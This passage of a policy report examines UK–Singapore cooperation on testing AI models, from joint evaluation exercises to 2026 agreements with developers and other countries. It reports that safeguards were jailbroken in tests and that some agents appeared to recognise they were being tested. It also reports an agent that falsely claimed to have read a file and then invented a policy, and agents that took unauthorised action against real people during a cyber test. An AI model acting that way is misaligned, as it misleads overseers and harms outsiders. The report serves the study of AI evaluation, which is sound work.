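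The UK and Singapore thus worked together less closely in this exercise than in the pilot. In its summary, the UK AI Security Institute named the countries that contributed to each part, but did not name the UK for the work on leakage and fraud or Singapore for the work on cybersecurity. Because all the models were anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether the two institutes tested any of the same models.

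### Since July 2025

The full reports on the second and third exercises came out as papers in January 2026, but they do not describe new tests. The institutes had already released evaluation reports in 2025, according to the website of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Adan and colleagues searched through October 2026 and found no further exercise, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has turned to writing guidance, with the UK as its coordinator for 2026. Members met in San Diego in late 2025 and agreed on basic principles, which the UK institute set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these principles, testers should state their aims in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and consider different languages and cultures. In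 July 2026 the members met again in Seoul, where they presented their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

Much of the guide covers problems the UK and Singapore had run into. It advises testers to always grade models by the same criteria. Whether to use the same prompts as well, which was the difficulty with SQuAD2.0, depends on what the testers want to know. The guide also recommends checking automated graders against human judgement on a sample of responses, and it has a section on debugging.

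It leaves out most of what the institutes learned in the third exercise, however, because it does not cover tests of agents. The members planned to cover agent testing next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore has continued its work on data leakage by agents in a joint test with South Korea, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). The UK did not take part in that test.

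## Did the joint work reach frontier models before release?

The UK and Singapore institutes have published no joint pre-release test of a frontier model. In autumn 2024, the UK and US institutes worked with Singapore to test a model that was already public. That same autumn, the UK and US institutes jointly tested an unreleased Anthropic model without Singapore.

### The models in the joint exercises

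Llama-3.1 405B, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, the models that the Network named in its exercises, were all open-weight and already public.

It is less clear whether Model A, the closed-weight model that Singapore tested in July 2025, had already been released. Closed-weight models can be sold to the public, and Singapore's testers could have used one with an ordinary access key. Model A was probably a released product, because early access for several governments at once would have been unusual enough to announce. Outsiders cannot check this inference while the model's name remains private.

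Most of the benchmarks were also public. A model may have been trained on public questions, in which case it will score higher on them than on new ones. That matters less here because the Network's aim was to improve testing methods.

Teo had promised to build capabilities and tools. A public model suits institutes that want to learn why their scores differ, because each can run the same version for as long as it likes and show its logs to the others. With an unreleased model, the developer decides how long the testers have. The choice of public models was therefore sensible on the narrower reading of the Bletchley Park promise, but the exercises fell short on the broader one.

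### The UK's tests with the US

Anthropic gave the UK and US institutes access to its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before releasing the model on 22 October 2024. The institutes shared their first findings with the company before the release. They published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November, a day before the Network's pilot results came out. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards.

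According to their 2024 technical report, staff at the US and UK institutes first ran trial versions of the tests on practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might hide the model's abilities. They corrected the prompts and the test environment before running the full tests.

The UK institute used 47 cyber challenges, 32 of which were privately developed. The model solved 36% of those at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, compared with 29% for the best older model. On the US institute's 40 public challenges, it solved 32.5%, slightly less than the best older model. In biology, it was well below human experts on most of the US institute's questions, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Both institutes also got past its safeguards. In the American tests, jailbreaks that were already public worked in most cases.

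The two institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. o1 solved 45% of the American cyber challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, but only 36% of the British apprentice-level tasks, against 46%. As in the Network's pilot, either set of results would have been misleading on its own. In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes cautioned that small differences might fall within the margins of error. The version they tested also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so they adapted their software to help it recover from errors.

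Each institute ran its own tests, despite the word "joint", but they helped each other with methods and with interpreting the findings. The UK left its biology results for both models out of the published accounts. The institutes said the Sonnet results should not be taken as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They also expected users to find better ways of bypassing its safeguards than the institutes had found in the time available.

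Singapore had no publicly reported role in either test. In their accounts, the two institutes name only themselves as the testers, and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) credit the same two. The UK may have told Singapore about the findings privately, but neither government has said so.

In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) described the Anthropic test and the exercise with Singapore as the first real signs of collaboration between institutes. He asked whether the UK's apparent reluctance to make developers hand over models for testing could hinder that collaboration. According to CSIS, the director of the US institute said all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with her institute on tests. Those commitments did not extend to the Network.

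The best defence of the UK and Singapore is that neither could grant the other access to a company's model, and a developer that gives two governments access to an unreleased model has not agreed to give it to a third. This is an inference, because no public source records that they asked a developer for shared access and were refused.

### The UK institute's later evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute has continued testing the most advanced models, mostly without other governments. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a November 2025 evaluation of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and 2026 evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

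Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of the value of early access. In April 2026, Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws across all major operating systems and web browsers. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model to selected firms and did not release it to the public. The UK institute tested the model and found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Singapore had to prepare for the model's effects without any published test of its own, and its Cyber Security Agency issued an advisory urging companies to patch their software and strengthen their logins.

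The UK institute still shares some evaluations with the US. In July 2026, it and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models.

The institute's list has no entry for a two-country test with Singapore. This is only weak evidence that no such test took place, because the list also omits the 2024 Memorandum of Cooperation, which certainly exists.

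The institute also disclosed an incident in 2026 in which AI agents, during a routine cyber test, took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its test environment. The incident may have made developers warier of letting more institutes run dangerous tests on their strongest models, though none has given it as a reason for excluding Singapore.

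### Singapore's tests with other countries

Singapore has run two-country tests with partners other than the UK. In August 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's website listed work with South Korea, Japan and Canada, but none with the UK outside the Network. The project with Japan involved translating local safety benchmarks into other languages. Singapore and Canada examined whether LLM judges grade consistently across languages.

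The test with South Korea checked whether agents leak private data during ordinary office work, when nobody is trying to trick them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes 11 scenarios, such as registering a new employee or handling a refund. Each institute ran every scenario ten times on three unnamed models, one with closed weights and two with open weights, for a total of 660 runs.

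The designers tried to correct a weakness of the Network's third exercise, in which some agents had appeared to detect that they were being tested. They replaced obviously fake names and web addresses and used another language model to simulate the user, but the simulated user sometimes invented details or asked for things outside the task.

The best model completed about 40% of its attempts with no mistakes and no leaks in Singapore's runs, and 8% in South Korea's. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in set-up and in the software around the agents. The three models ranked in the same order in both sets of runs, so the comparison between models was more reliable than the scores.

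The weakest model could also look safer than it was. In South Korea's runs, 82% of its safety checks did not apply because the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked anything. In another case, an agent failed to open a file containing data-sharing rules. It reported that it had read the file, then made up a policy and followed it.

This work shows that Singapore can design and run a two-country test and publish the results, so lack of ability does not explain why there is no published test with the UK. The institutes' different priorities are a more likely reason, though neither has confirmed this.

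### Singapore's agreements with developers

In 2026 Singapore began to approach the companies directly. IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft on 12 June to develop ways of testing models, including in different languages. Lee reported that the two would also explore ways to access frontier models, which does not amount to a right to test them.

Microsoft also offers indirect access to frontier models. IMDA acknowledged that the company was not a leading developer in the way that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but pointed out that it has its own model and offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud platform. Models on such a platform have normally already been released, so this access would probably not help with pre-deployment testing. IMDA wanted earlier access in principle, saying it would let "trusted partners" strengthen their defences.

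Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 14 October. It provides for technical exchanges with Singapore's safety institutions on testing standards and incident response, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt*. In the clearest public statement on the subject, Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, Michael Sellitto, said at a press conference the same day that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

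Singapore's commercial weight had not given it early access. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, had led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February, and more than 1,500 officers at its government technology agency use the company's coding tool. Anthropic was also working to host its frontier models in Singapore but had no plans yet for a research operation there, according to *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026). Local hosting would not necessarily give the government earlier access to the models.

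By then, the US government was also deciding who could use the companies' models. In June 2026, it barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks later, it let the company release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). When a member of parliament asked how Singapore would secure continued access, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (2026) replied that frontier models were helpful for specific uses such as advanced research.

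The order might therefore have prevented a willing developer from admitting Singapore's testers in the summer of 2026. But it came two and a half years after the partnership was announced, so it does not explain any earlier lack of access.

### The Network's turn to measurement

The Network moved further from testing particular models. After the San Diego meeting, its members took "safety" out of its name and made the UK its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release of 9 December 2025, attributed the change to the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with the technology. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names. Politics may also have influenced the Network's decision, but its members have not said so.

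The July 2026 guide is the main product of this shift. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote it for third-party evaluators, who will mostly use tests other people designed. It advises them to check that a benchmark measures what they want to know and is hard enough to distinguish between strong models.

If evaluators adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the prompts may work only on those questions. The guide therefore recommends separate sets of questions: a handful for exploring the model's behaviour, roughly 70–80% for refining the prompts, and the other 20–30% for the final test. It also recommends running each question several times, keeping full logs, and looking for signs that the model has cheated or recognised the test.

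The guide names both Inspect and Moonshot as suitable software. This is a modest success for the partnership on Teo's terms, because both governments now endorse advice that includes each country's tools.

The guide would be much less useful for repeating the Sonnet test, in which the British and American institutes used four techniques: questions and answers, agent tasks, probing by experts, and red teaming. It covers only the first in any depth. Singapore's own contribution in July was an article, listed by the UK AI Security Institute, about testing whole AI systems as people use them.

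Before the Network's first meeting, CSIS had warned that collaboration takes up staff time and that the Seoul Statement set no specific goals for it. Written guidance answers part of that criticism because it is a concrete product, and members can agree on it without access to an unreleased model.

### The UK's agreements with other countries in 2026

The UK institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview interested other governments. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said the UK would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Three agreements followed within six months.

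Three documents set out the terms: the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

| Partner | Date in 2026 | Main terms on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 25 May | Share information on frontier abilities, work on best practice in testing, allow for staff exchanges |
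| Germany | 30 June | Share best practice in evaluation, align research priorities, exchange expertise |
| Canada | 13 October | Hold regular exchanges on frontier abilities and test methods, explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |

None of the published terms includes a promise to test a model together before its release. Even Canada, whose agreement comes closest, has agreed only to explore coordinated evaluations. On this point, Singapore is no worse off than the UK's other partners apart from the US.

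The Canadian agreement differs from Singapore's in two ways. It renews a partnership from May 2024, whereas the UK and Singapore do not appear to have announced by early December 2026 that they were renewing their memorandum. It also provides for the UK and Canada to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Australia, New Zealand and the US but not Singapore.
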